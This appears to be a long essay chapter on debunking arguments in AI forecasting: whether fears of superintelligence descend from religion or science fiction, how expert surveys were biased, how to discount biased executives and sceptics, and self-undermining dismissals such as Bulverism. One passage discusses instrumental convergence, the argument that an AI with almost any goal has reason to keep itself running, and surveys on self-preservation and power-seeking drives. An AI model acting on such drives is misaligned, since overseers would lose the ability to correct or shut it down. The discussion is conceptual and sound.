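*The Politics of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan 2025) traces the idea of superintelligence to science fiction, mentioning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*. O'Sullivan calls AI executives' warnings "politics masked as predictions". The computer scientist Cal Newport likewise dismisses the idea of self-improving AI as a "trope" that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s (Newport 2026, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale*).

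### Resemblance, descent and present belief

A critic who calls the forecast "the Book of Revelation with computers" could mean that it resembles an apocalyptic story, that it descends from one, or that people believe it today because of one.

A critic can show that a forecast resembles a religious or science fiction story just by comparing texts, as Geraci does. Showing that the forecast descends from the story requires evidence of who read whom, since people can arrive at similar ideas separately. Showing that people believe the forecast because of the story requires evidence that they would not believe it if they had never come across the story. This last claim is the causal premise of a debunking argument and the only one of the three that directly challenges anyone's justification. Even if it is correct, the forecast could still be true.

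Newport's remark shows that a forecast's origins reveal little about whether it is right. He traces the trope to a 1965 paper by I. J. Good, an early optimist about AI. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an even better one. Nobody could test any part of this in 1965. METR can now estimate how much AI speeds up AI research, and the age of Good's idea doesn't affect that estimate. Newport also objects that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. If he is right, that is a good objection regardless of where the idea came from.

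A forecast can also descend from an older one without relying on its premises. Kurzweil's forecast requires a law that holds throughout the history of the universe, while the executive's only requires the trend in his chart to last three more years, so refuting Kurzweil would not undermine it. But a forecaster who has no chart, and expects progress to accelerate because it always has, relies on Kurzweil's premise even if she has never heard of him.

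### Did expert surveys inherit the singularity?

Fisher and Severini make a more specific charge against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread concern about AI. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts for his dates. Fisher and Severini argue that singularity thinking was so common among AI researchers that it probably shaped their answers. If so, Bostrom's use of surveys hid the influence of singularity thinking without removing it, and his readers were mistaking an inherited belief for independent evidence.

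Bostrom had run one of these surveys himself. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports replies from 170 of about 550 people. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 per cent of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. People who thought the subject was silly were less likely to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, refused to fill in "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three then answered, too few to show what the rest thought.

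The differences between the groups are more informative:

| Group | Replies | Year with an even chance of human-level AI (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences on general AI | 72 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
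| Most-cited AI researchers | 29 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

Müller and Bostrom also asked which lines of research would contribute most to human-level AI, and the answers help to show who shared the singularity tradition. Forty-six per cent of the general AI group chose whole brain emulation, which means reproducing a brain in a computer. This is close to the hope that Geraci describes. None of the most-cited researchers chose it, yet their median date for human-level AI was only ten years later than the general AI group's. They probably did not get that date from the singularity tradition.

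The groups disagreed much more about what would happen next. The general AI group put the probability of catastrophe three times as high as the most-cited researchers did. Fisher and Severini's charge is therefore stronger against the survey's figures for superintelligence and catastrophe than against its dates for human-level AI. But the higher figures could have an explanation other than inheritance. Many people at the philosophy conference were critical of grand claims about AI, and they still put the chance of catastrophe at 18 per cent. They may have known the arguments better and found them persuasive.

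Katja Grace's team reduced selection bias in its 2023 survey by writing to about 20,000 authors from six leading AI venues and describing the subject only as "the future of AI progress". The published version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), reports that only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

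To look for independent grounds, the team also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had moved towards human level since they started working in it. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. Asked directly about AI that could do every task, respondents gave 24 years. Someone can judge progress in speech recognition without having heard of Vinge, so the similar figures suggest that the direct answers could rest on experience. This evidence is weak because respondents had to guess how far away human level was. As in the 2016 survey, they also gave a much later date when asked about occupations instead of tasks. This inconsistency makes it unlikely that they were reciting a creed or that they had worked out their answers carefully.

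Committed believers don't account for the survey's figures for extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that people who had thought at most "a little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or something similarly severe, the same as everyone else. People who have hardly thought about a subject may be the most likely to rely on films, but another result counts against that explanation. When Grace and colleagues asked which of eleven traits some leading AI systems would have by 2043, respondents rated taking actions to gain power the least likely, though anyone who had taken their expectations from *The Terminator* should have put it near the top.

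Another way to look for inheritance is to ask people selected for something unrelated to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts, collected that spring, of when AI would outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80 per cent that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Superforecasters earn the title mostly by predicting geopolitical events, so their dates can't be due to a career in AI, though they may still have absorbed the same stories as everyone else.

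A researcher could find out by studying the forecasters' reasons. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's experts wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts in the first three rounds. The researcher could count how many of these explanations cite measurements and how many offer only an analogy or a familiar scenario, then see whose forecasts change when the measurements do. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. The apocalyptic story was the same in both years, so it can't explain the change by itself, although people may have heard it more often in 2026.

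### Other stories of doom and salvation

If resembling an apocalyptic story discredited a forecast, it would discredit the fear of nuclear war. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities, and the survivors establish a peaceful world state. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932. The following year, provoked by Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He kept his patent on it secret because Wells had shown him what it might lead to. In 1934 there was good reason to doubt that Szilard's idea would work, because he did not know of an element that could sustain the reaction, but the fact that he had read about atomic bombs in a novel was not a further reason.

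Climate change also fits the pattern when it is told as a story in which people have sinned against nature, a reckoning is coming, and they can save the world if they change their ways. But the physics does not depend on that story. When the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal would warm the Earth, he expected the warmth to be pleasant. Some campaigners have gone much further than the physics and predicted that humanity will soon die out. Their forecasts resemble the apocalypse more closely and have much less evidence behind them.

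The pattern also fits prophecies that failed. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, a date they calculated from the Book of Daniel. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) compares the fear of AI with a list of such dates.

Resemblance could still be weak evidence against a forecast if false warnings had the pattern more often than true ones. Suppose 90 per cent of false warnings of global catastrophe and 60 per cent of true ones have it. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 / 0.9, or two thirds, which would lower a forecast's probability from 20 to 14 per cent. The ratio is unlikely to be much lower, because anyone who warns of a great danger has to describe the disaster and will usually suggest how to avoid it. How often past prophecies failed is a separate question, and the answer depends on which ones we count.

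Miller's followers would have reached the same date whatever was happening in the world in 1844. By contrast, physicists who did not share Szilard's fears could test whether a chain reaction was possible, and anyone with enough thermometer readings can check whether the Earth is warming. Henry Adams is a harder case because he did start from measurements. His forecast failed because the growth of coal mining is very weak evidence about the growth of thought. The executive's forecast about research has better support, since the tests on his chart measure some of the abilities that research requires. Those tests are weaker evidence for the further steps in the forecast that people will lose control of AI.

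### Why a familiar story calls for stricter checks

A critic can accept all this and reply that a familiar story makes a weak argument feel strong. There is good evidence that stories affect even professional forecasters. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe asking one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The invasion made a better story by supplying a cause, and the second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

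The argument that people will lose control of AI could benefit in the same way. Suppose it has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent. Someone who has watched the steps follow one another in a film may treat the whole sequence as a single, likely event.

A forecast may also borrow an assumption from fiction without justifying it. West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) traces today's fears of AI to stories such as Arthur C. Clarke's 1965 story in *Playboy*. In such stories, a sufficiently complex system spontaneously becomes superintelligent and acquires an overpowering survival instinct. The post complains that rich and powerful people now believe this. Researchers who worry about AI usually rely instead on *instrumental convergence*, the argument that a system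 with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running. This argument doesn't require a survival instinct, so showing that the instinct comes from fiction doesn't refute it.

Some people seem to accept the conclusion without the argument. Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Fifty-one per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would "spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI, but 63 per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the standard argument for this claim. At least 14 per cent therefore agreed while knowing no more than the argument's name. They may have had another reason, for example that AI learns from human writing and could copy human motives, or they may have been thinking of films.

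Field's other results fit less well with the idea that films cause the worry. The experts who knew least about the technical ideas were also the least worried, although they had presumably seen the same films as everyone else. The technical arguments may have persuaded those who read them, or people who were already worried may have read more of them.

The critic's reply is therefore a good reason to check whether each step of the argument would convince someone who had never seen a film about robots. Experimenters could also test the reply by giving people a version of the argument with a deliberate error in one step. If people who know the story well are slower to notice the error, familiarity is lowering their standards. A reader who has checked every step and found it sound has no further reason to discount the forecast because it descends from religion or science fiction.

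## Do the same explanations apply to the sceptics?

Sceptics have interests and favourite stories too. The critic who told the conference that the executive was raising money may lecture at a university where students hand in AI-written essays. He may also have said in print for years that the technology is about to stall. The executive could answer, "Of course he says that, he is afraid for his job." If the critic distrusts the executive because people believe what suits them, he has made a *symmetric dismissal*, a debunking explanation that applies equally to those who offer it and to their opponents.

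### From bias to discount

Both men want the audience to give the other's word less weight. Ballantyne divides this kind of reasoning into two claims:

1. *Bias premise.* A thinker is biased about a claim p.
2. *Debunking conclusion.* We have reason to reduce our confidence in that thinker's report about p.

Bias here means a tendency to form inaccurate or unreasonable beliefs in some situation. A biased person may be right on a particular occasion, but their tendency to err makes their testimony weaker evidence. Ballantyne finds little wrong with discounting someone's testimony on the premise that they are biased. The difficulty is finding a good reason to accept that premise, and he examines four ways of doing so.

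The executive might argue that he has good reasons for his forecast, so the critic must be mistaken. He might add that the critic is clever and knows the evidence, so only bias can explain the mistake. Ballantyne calls this *dogmatic dismissal* and rejects it, because it would let anyone with reasons for a view dismiss everybody who disagrees, including people who know far more.

Sometimes the evidence leaves only one reasonable view. Members of the Flat Earth Society have seen the photographs from space, and some kind of bias best explains why they aren't convinced. Someone who knows about the mathematical results of 2026 and still insists that AI can't do serious mathematics is in a similar position. But we have no evidence that strong about what AI will have done to the economy in three years, so neither camp can infer bias in this way from the other's forecasts. Ballantyne thinks the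 same is true of most of the disputes people care about.

A third method is to point to a biasing factor. In an example from David Christensen, you hear a contest for school musicians and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own, because fathers are seldom impartial about their children's playing. But suppose he is also a professional judge of such contests, trained to avoid favouring his own students. Ballantyne calls this an *enlightening factor*, something that tends to offset the bias, and it removes your reason to discount his opinion.

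The critic has to show that a need for money tends to bias forecasts like the executive's, that the executive has this need, and that nothing offsets the bias. People can easily convince themselves of the last point by not looking, so Ballantyne adds that they must have searched properly for enlightening factors, which would offset a bias. For example, the executive might have a record of moving his dates back when results disappointed him, and the critic might have tenure or have bet his own money on his prediction.

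Ballantyne doubts that people are good at the rest of the task either. Experiments show that people sometimes overestimate how biased others are. People also tend to attribute others' actions to their character and overlook their circumstances. If a cyclist crashes, we think he is reckless, though he may be a careful rider who was late for an appointment. Similarly, an executive may sound overconfident on stage because the organisers asked him for one bold prediction.

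Finally, someone might argue that one side must be biased and that it is the other side. The philosopher Richard Fumerton defended his own use of this reasoning. It works only if the person using it has good reason to think himself unbiased, and psychologists have found that people are poor judges of their own bias.

### The bias blind spot

The *bias blind spot* is the tendency to see bias more readily in other people than in oneself. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. Stanford students might simply have thought themselves cleverer than most Americans, so another 30 compared themselves with their classmates instead. The gap was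 smaller, at 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport gave a similar result.

In a further study, participants who had rated themselves better than average still insisted that their ratings were accurate, even after reading how this bias could have affected them.

But the students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates for procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long their work would take, although the difference could have been due to chance. Pronin and colleagues suggest that people admit to these failings because they are hard to overlook. Someone who promised a manuscript for September and is still writing it in November knows that the estimate was wrong. If this is right, forecasters and sceptics who make predictions with short deadlines should find it easier to notice their own errors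 than those who make predictions about the distant future.

In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007), Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler looked for the cause of the blind spot. They report that people judging their own bias paid more attention to their thoughts and motives than to their behaviour, but did not do this when judging others. Looking inward is a poor way to find a bias, because we don't notice most biases as they affect us. *The Introspection Illusion* (Pronin, 2009) describes an experiment in which students watched an interview with a lecturer who had a foreign accent. Those who saw him behave warmly found his accent more pleasant than those who saw him behave coldly. The students were unaware of this influence, and claimed instead that the accent had made them like or dislike him. The executive and the critic may each look inward and find only a sincere interest in the truth,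 but suspect the other of bias because of the other's job.

Later research casts some doubt on this explanation. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) tested it against two others in experiments with 653 and 404 people. Participants again rated themselves as less biased than the average respondent, by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

The results did not support the idea that people who claim to be less biased really are. Participants who scored higher on tests of reasoning had slightly larger blind spots, but their actual susceptibility to the biases did not explain this. The results also gave little support to Pronin and Kugler's explanation. Participants said they relied more on how people generally behave than on introspection, even when judging themselves, and differences in their use of introspection accounted for only about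 1 per cent of the variation in the blind spot.

Mandel and colleagues favour the remaining explanation, that the questions themselves produce much of the effect. Participants read that people show a certain bias and then have to say whether the average respondent shows it. They naturally repeat what they have just read when rating others, but it gives them less information about themselves. As this explanation predicts, 74 per cent of participants in the first experiment rated others above the middle of the scale, while only 50 per cent rated themselves there. Their ratings of themselves also varied more.

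This evidence is indirect. People who really overlooked their own biases would also rate themselves above the middle less often. Self-ratings should also vary more anyway, because individuals differ from one another more than guesses about the average person do. A better test would be to change what participants read about people in general and check whether the gap changes.

Even if the blind spot is smaller than Pronin thought, honest introspection does not give the executive or the critic good reason to think himself unbiased. Arguing against one's own first judgement, as psychologists recommend, may not help much either. Ballantyne reports that people who try hard to do this sometimes become more convinced they were right. He concludes that we can seldom discount our opponents as easily as we would like, so their disagreement should lower our confidence more than it usually does.

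### What might bias a sceptic?

In an essay from a Boston University research group, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues argue that writers, artists and academics have turned to weak arguments against AI because it threatens their incomes and status. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compares asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber. They also say that this explanation refutes none of the critics' arguments, and they go on to examine three of them.

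Some sceptics claim that chatbots do serious harm to the environment. Kumar and colleagues calculate that a year of heavy use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the average American is responsible for about 14 tonnes a year. They add that people worried little about data centres for decades, until AI had angered people for other reasons. Such timing can be evidence of bias, but the industry's fast-growing demand for electricity could also explain it.

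A threatened livelihood doesn't clearly bias people against forecasts of transformative AI. A translator may take comfort in believing that AI will never translate well. But if she wants the government to restrict AI, it helps her to believe that AI will soon take millions of jobs. Kumar and colleagues count mass unemployment and even extinction among the better arguments against AI, so someone looking for reasons to condemn the technology could easily come to believe these forecasts. A critic of the sceptics has to show which way the translator's fear for her job moved her beliefs, just as a critic of the executive has to show that money changed his.

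The bias from professional reputation has a clearer direction. Someone who has told audiences for ten years that AI is about to stall will find it embarrassing to say publicly that he was wrong. We can test him by his old statements, as we tested the fundraiser. If he named tasks that AI would not manage, and became less confident when it managed them, he was following the evidence. If he replaced each task with a harder one and remained just as confident of a stall, he resembles the analyst who switched curves whenever one went flat. Reputation can also bias forecasters, since a researcher who became famous for predicting AI by 2027 will be reluctant to change the date.

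Political loyalty may also explain some scepticism. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argues that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI, for reasons both good and bad. Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, compares this refusal to the right's denial of climate change twenty years ago. The comparison is fair to people who deny what AI can already do, because they can check, but much less fair to people who doubt a forecast that nobody can check yet. A pattern across a whole movement also doesn't show why any one member holds a view. Better evidence of political loyalty would be a commentator who changed their forecast soon after their party changed its line, when no new results had appeared, whether they became more sceptical or more enthusiastic.

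Other explanations attribute scepticism to a need for comfort. Mind Matters (2026) reports a claim by a writer named Rosenberg that society has entered denial, the first stage of grief, and complains that Rosenberg names no one who is in denial. A deeper problem is that the theory of grief has a stage for almost every response. A sceptic who doubts the forecast counts as in denial, one who objects to AI as angry, and one who asks for regulation as bargaining. If the theory fits whatever sceptics do, their behaviour can't be evidence for it.

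Still, the belief that AI will change little is convenient, because then nobody has to rethink a career or a pension. Worsnip's argument about convenient beliefs therefore applies to it, as it does to the billionaire's views on tax. The argument also applies to people who expect AI to cure their illnesses. A sceptic has less reason to suspect himself of wishful thinking if he finds his conclusion alarming, perhaps because he has invested his savings in AI companies.

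People may also doubt the forecast because they habitually expect the future to resemble the present. This is usually a good habit, and in the 2022 forecasting tournament a formula that merely extended current trends did at least as well as most participants. But the executive is also extending a trend, because he expects AI's abilities to keep growing as they have. At some point that growth will be incompatible with ordinary life continuing as it has, and calling either expectation a bias doesn't help to decide which is wrong.

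Some sceptics are out of date rather than biased. Kumar and colleagues say that many critics have used only models that are several years old. That is a good reason to discount such critics' descriptions of what AI can do, and they could easily fix this by trying a current model.

### Why the camps disagree

If bias were the main source of disagreement, we might expect the two sides to dispute plain facts or to want different things. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. They sorted the premises by type and compared those of optimists and pessimists to find *root* disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. The table gives the average share of each type in two of the debates.

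| Type of premise | Extinction: share of premises | Extinction: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Speakers spent much of their time on present facts but disagreed about them relatively little. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. In a third debate, about AI companions, speakers seemed to differ more over values and what counts as a real relationship, but there were too few arguments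 to be sure.

Koçak and colleagues studied what people said, not why they said it, so their results do not rule out bias. A biased speaker might well accept the published test scores but let his wishes influence his long-term forecast, as the investment banks' stock analysts seem to have done. The results do show where each side would have to produce evidence to change the other's mind.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, and asked them to work out together why they disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring the groups closer together, but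 the answer to one of the best was likely to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

The groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. This suggests that the sceptics could imagine AI doing great harm. Much of the dispute was about how soon the harm would come and how severe it would be.

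After months of discussion, nearly all of the original gap remained. Bias can survive discussion, but two unbiased people can also stay far apart, so we can't tell from this how much of the gap was due to bias. Suppose one person initially gives a forecast a 1 per cent chance and another gives it 30 per cent, because they disagree about how often the world changes suddenly. Both then see evidence that is four times as likely if the forecast is true, and both respond correctly. The first moves to 4 per cent and the second to 63 per cent, so they end up further apart even though neither is biased.

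### Discounting both sides

Suppose a listener gives the executive's forecast a 20 per cent chance before anyone speaks. As before, the executive would make it with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false. Let the critic be equally biased in the other direction, so that he would deny the forecast with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.95 if it were false. The likelihood ratio for both statements together, assuming the two men speak independently, is

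(0.95 / 0.8) × (0.8 / 0.95) = 1.

The listener should stay at 20 per cent. She shouldn't move to 50 per cent just because there are two sides, or to the midpoint between their forecasts. If the executive says 90 per cent and the critic says 2, the midpoint is 46 per cent, which comes entirely from two statements she has just decided to ignore. Either man could also move the midpoint in his favour by making a more extreme claim.

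She needs direct evidence, such as all five of the executive's charts, to improve on her estimate of 20 per cent. She also has to ask where her original 20 per cent came from, because she may have taken it from people who share the executive's bias or the critic's.

The two statements cancel only if the biases are equally strong. Suppose the critic is more candid and would deny the forecast with probability 0.4 if it were true and 0.9 if it were false. His denial is then much stronger evidence than the executive's forecast, and the listener's estimate should fall to 12 per cent. If the executive were more candid, her estimate should rise. She can't assume that the biases are equal just because each speaker has one.

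It also matters how well researchers have documented a bias. They have measured how much sponsorship affects drug trials, which gives some basis for discounting what an AI executive says, though AI companies may differ from drug companies. The evidence that academics underestimate AI because they fear for their jobs is mostly anecdotal. That makes it less clear how far to discount the academics, but it doesn't show that their bias is smaller, since researchers may have studied money more only because it is easier to count. How each group revised its old forecasts would be better evidence than the strength of its motives.

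Ballantyne suggests borrowing a practice from universities and journals, where department heads and editors step aside from decisions in which they have a stake. The executive and the critic could both do this by agreeing on a test and letting people with no stake in AI grade it.

### Sceptics who explain nobody away

A sceptic doesn't need a theory about why forecasters believe what they do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast the transformation happens. Narayanan and Kapoor counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies in their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), so by calling AI normal they did not mean that its effects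 would be small.

Kapoor and colleagues apply this to medicine. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure nearly every disease soon may overlook clinical trials, which take years even if AI finds promising drugs at once. But they don't think this settles the matter, because regulators might find faster ways to test drugs, for instance by running some tests on computers. They are as critical of people who want to keep every existing institution unchanged as they are of those who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle.

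Kapoor and colleagues also question whether AI can do research without much human help. They argue that AI has improved rapidly on tasks with answers that are easy to check, but much less on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. One set of rejected papers is weak evidence about what AI will be able to do in three years, but they plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, and later results could show that they are wrong.

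The executive could still look for a motive. Kapoor and colleagues have just founded a research organisation to study the obstacles that slow AI's effects, and Narayanan and Kapoor are well known for saying that such obstacles matter. A listener with no evidence beyond their word should allow for that interest, as she would for Christiano's career interest. But their argument depends on how long drug trials take and what reviewers think of papers written by AI. If the trials become much shorter, or reviewers begin to accept the papers, those changes will give the executive a better objection than their careers do.

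## When does a dismissal undermine itself?

A *self-undermining dismissal* is a debunking explanation that removes the reasons for accepting it. Suppose a critic tells the conference that nothing AI researchers say about their field is worth believing, and adds that an AI researcher told him so. If the audience accepts the dismissal, they have to disregard the researcher, and then they have no reason left to accept it. Critics who explain forecasters away run this risk because they rely on a theory of why people hold their beliefs, and that theory could undermine their own case. Kapoor and colleagues may be wrong about drug trials, but their argument doesn't rely on such a theory.

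A listener can discount both the executive, who may need money, and the critic, who may fear for his job. She loses two opinions, but her dismissal doesn't undermine itself, because her evidence that money and fear bias people didn't come from either man.

### A premise that covers everyone

In an essay of the 1940s, C. S. Lewis described the habit of explaining people away through an invented boy named Ezekiel Bulver. Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." He realises that he need never refute anyone again. Lewis called this *Bulverism*. In the extract that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, he defines it as assuming "without discussion" that someone is wrong and then explaining how he became so silly. Lewis gives the example of a man who says he has a large bank balance.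 Studying the man's wishes won't show whether this is wishful thinking. Someone has to add up the figures, and there is an error to explain only if he got them wrong.

Lewis's advice applies well to the executive's chart, which anyone can check. It applies less well when the executive offers only his word, because the audience then has no calculation to check and his motive matters from the start.

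Lewis also argued against followers of Freud and Marx. FEE, an American free-market education group, retells one of his examples, in which people say that Elizabeth I was a great queen and a Freudian answers that they all have a mother-complex. Lewis asks whether such causes taint all thoughts or only some. If they taint all thoughts, they taint Freud's and Marx's theories too, and if they taint only some, the Freudian needs another way to find out which. According to a passage quoted in A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Bulverists avoid the question by holding that their opponents' beliefs have causes and their own have reasons.

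The same argument works against a critic who says that people believe what suits them. If he means that people hold all their beliefs only because those beliefs suit them, then he too believes this only because it suits him, by saving him from studying the chart. His premise might still be true, but he could have no good grounds for it. If he means only that people often believe what suits them, he can have good grounds, but he hasn't yet shown that the executive is doing so.

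A critic can safely use the premise that people believe what suits them against someone who already holds it. If an executive has dismissed academics on those grounds, the critic doesn't have to accept the premise to apply it to the executive's forecast, but doing so shows only that the executive is inconsistent.

The sociologist Karl Mannheim faced the same difficulty in *Ideology and Utopia* (1929). Marxists had explained their opponents' ideas by the opponents' class, and Mannheim wanted to turn this political weapon into a science. In a passage that Neurath (1930) quotes, he thought this required the courage to treat one's own position as ideological too. The philosopher Max Horkheimer (1930), in *A New Concept of Ideology?*, asked why, if social position shapes all thought, insight is not "just as situationally determined as the error". *Ideology, Epistemology and Work* recounts that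 the Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács later mocked Mannheim for seeming to exempt "floating" intellectuals from his own principle.

This objection doesn't refute Mannheim, because he denied that a social origin makes a belief false or baseless. He judged ideas partly by whether they helped people find their way in present conditions, and he called ideas false when they had outlived the conditions they suited. A theory about the social origins of all thought can therefore be true despite its own social origins. Neurath, who defended Marxism, pointed out that Marxists had always seen their own theory as the ideology of the working class, and they obviously didn't think this made it false.

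Mannheim avoids refuting himself, but Horkheimer pointed out that once "ideology" applies to all thought, calling an idea ideological is no longer an accusation. Similarly, a critic who thinks that everyone's social circle shapes their view of AI can't discredit the executive by pointing out that he has a social circle. The critic has to show what is wrong with the executive's circle in particular.

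### Can doubt stop spreading?

White asked whether we can admit doubts about the origins of some beliefs without those doubts spreading to all the others. In 2016, the philosopher Regina Rini argued that psychological debunkers in ethics can't stop the spread. One of her targets was an experiment by Matthew Liao and colleagues, in which participants read about a runaway trolley heading for five people. Pressing a button would divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one person. The side track loops back, so the trolley would still kill the five if that person were not in the way. Participants' views on whether pressing the button was permissible depended on which case, if any, they had read beforehand. A debunker concludes that these views are unreliable, because the order in which people read about actions can't make those actions right or wrong.

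Shang Long Yeo, in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, sets out Rini's objection in steps:

1. To show that reading order is morally irrelevant, the debunker relies on other moral judgements.
2. If those judgements resemble the ones he has discredited, they may be unreliable too.
3. To show that they are reliable, he needs still more moral judgements, which raise the same doubt.

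Rini concludes that if this regress never ends, the debunker never has adequate grounds for his conclusion. She compares him to someone testing whether a cat can recognise spiders, who has to be able to recognise spiders himself.

Yeo replies with a different test of the cat. Someone puts a spider in one box and a ball of dust in another. Over many trials, the cat pounces on each box about half the time. As long as nobody switches the boxes, you can conclude that the cat is bad at recognising spiders without knowing which box holds the spider. Likewise, the debunker needs to know only that the right answer doesn't change with reading order, not what that answer is.

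We can test AI forecasts in the same way. Researchers in the 2016 survey gave a much later date for machines taking over every occupation than for machines outperforming people at every task. These events should come close together, so at least one of the dates is probably very inaccurate. We can tell this without having our own view on when AI will arrive.

Yeo also distinguishes two doubts about the judgements a debunker relies on. The first is that they have the same flaw as the judgements being attacked, which the debunker can test. In another experiment, reading order did not change people's views about pushing someone off a bridge to stop a trolley, so the debunker can rely on those views. The second doubt is that the judgements might have some unspecified flaw. This applies to all reasoning, so it is not a special objection to debunking.

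Even if some doubt does come back to the debunker's premise, it usually weakens the premise without destroying it. Yeo uses three numbers between 0 and 1. D is how strongly the premise discredits the judgements under attack, S is how much that discredits the similar judgements behind the premise, and B is how much the premise depends on those. If the premise gains 0.1 units of support, its net gain after one round of doubt is

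0.1 − (0.1 × D × S × B).

With D at 0.5, S at 0.7 and B at 1, the net gain is 0.065. Weakening the premise also makes the judgements under attack slightly more credible again, which restores some of the premise's support. If we repeat these adjustments until the gain settles, it ends at about 0.074. The first round cancels the whole gain only if all three numbers are 1.

A local debunking explanation doesn't undermine itself if the evidence for it comes from a method that the explanation doesn't call into question. Psychologists who hold that introspection misses most biases rely on experiments, not on their own introspection. Similarly, a critic who says that money biases executives can rely on evidence from drug trials and stock recommendations without trusting an executive.

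This also answers White's question for most disputes about AI. Evidence of a particular flaw is a reason to doubt only the beliefs that are likely to share it. If the fundraiser's old scripts never changed with the results, we should doubt the other promises he makes to investors, but not what he says about the office's opening hours. The mere possibility of bias applies to every belief, so it gives us no special reason to doubt the executive's.

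### The hidden forecast

Some critics say that no one can predict technology. If a critic concludes from this that AI will still be a minor office tool in three years, he is also predicting technology, so if his premise is true, he has no grounds for his conclusion.

He could drop the conclusion and keep the premise, but then he can't treat the executive's forecast as almost certainly false. Someone with no idea when AI will do most research has to spread her probability over many dates, including early ones. If she is sure it will happen within sixty years and thinks every year equally likely, she should put the chance of it happening in the next three years at 5 per cent, or at 10 per cent if she chooses thirty years instead of sixty. She needs a view about technology to justify that choice.

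A better version of the critic's argument is that technological revolutions are rare and forecasters have not been able to tell which years will bring one. This version doesn't undermine itself, because he relies on a count of past revolutions and claims only that forecasters do no better than that count. But he now accepts that we can learn something about the future of technology from a record of the past. The executive says the same about his chart, so the two disagree about which record to extend.

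### An explanation for every statement

An executive's words don't support a critic's claim that they are a sales pitch if the critic would have dismissed anything else the executive said as self-serving. For example, a critic might say that the executive is selling when he promises miracles and selling more subtly when he warns of disaster. If the executive said that AI had stalled, the same critic would say that he was trying to keep regulators away.

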